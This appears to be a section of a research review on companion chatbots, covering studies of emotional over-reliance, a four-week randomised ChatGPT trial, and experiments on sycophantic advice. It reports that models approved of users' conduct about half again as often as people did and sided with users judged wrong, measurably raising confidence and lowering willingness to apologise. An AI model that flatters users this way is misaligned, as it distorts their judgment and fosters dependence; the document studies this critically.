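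How common dependence on companion chatbots appears depends on how researchers define it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found behaviour relevant to emotional over-reliance in 9.8% of 12,726 messages from people seeking companionship. Nearly two thirds of the interactions contained at least one such message, but a small number of relationships accounted for many of these messages. The most common behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which people also do with friends and acquaintances. Deferring emotionally to the AI made up 5% of the codes, and the researchers recorded "autonomy loss" only twice.

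### A four-week trial of chatbot use

Observational studies can't easily separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who uses it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do so with a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice).

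People who used ChatGPT more each day finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they spent less time with other people. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The finding is the trial's best-known result, but it is correlational because participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

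The randomised part gave less clear results. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text. The largest of these differences was 0.11 on a five-point scale, and the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared with heavy use.

Adjusting for time also undermines the random assignment, because it no longer compares similar people. People with the engaging voice talked for about six minutes a day on average, and people with text for just over four. Someone who spent six minutes on text was therefore keener than most of that group, while six minutes was typical for voice. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, only associations with heavier voluntary use, which is probably the safest reading.

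The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user about 28, so the trial is weak evidence about use as heavy as Adam Raine's. Its measure of dependence covers whether people feel distressed without the chatbot and think they need it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists the same outcomes. A person could score low on all of these outcomes and still let ChatGPT make every important decision.

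### Experiments on sycophantic advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgment more directly. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

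They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each participant received either a sycophantic response, which approved of their behaviour in a dispute, or one that disapproved of it. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Participants | Situation | Belief in being right, with sycophantic AI | Willingness to repair |
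|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| 801 | Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 800 | Live chat about a real dispute of their own | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants were randomly assigned to the responses, so the difference between the responses must have caused these results. In the live chat, eight exchanges shifted people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. The effect on their willingness to make amends was half as large.

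Making the AI's tone neutral and machine-like instead of warm did not make its advice less persuasive. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made people trust it less, but it influenced them just as much. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves, such as California's SB 243, may therefore do little to protect users from bad advice.

Participants also rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic AI for similar advice. Some called it "objective" or "fair". These results fit the approval ratings in the Claude study but are stronger evidence, because the two groups here differed only by chance in who they were and what they wanted to discuss.

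Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral responses as approval. The experiment therefore can't show how far each chatbot moved users from what they would have concluded alone. Some of the gap could come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves, in which case both chatbots influenced their users.

It is also unclear who was right in the real disputes discussed in the live chats, because the researchers heard only one side. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit forum had judged the participant's side to be wrong, so greater confidence was probably misplaced. But some participants in the live chats may have had good reason not to apologise, and a chatbot that pressed them to make amends would have distorted their judgment.

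The experiments measured what people believed and intended immediately after a response, so they don't show whether anyone later refused to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. One study followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks as they repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with an AI. Sycophantic AI consistently made people feel good at the time, but it didn't make them more open to being wrong or more connected to other people. Dealing with other people also came to feel like harder work.

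If that result holds up, it could help explain the withdrawal families describe in the lawsuits, since someone who has grown used to constant agreement may find other people's objections tiresome. Three weeks is too short to show whether people drop their friends. To find out, researchers would have to follow users for months and include a group that discusses the same dilemmas without a chatbot.
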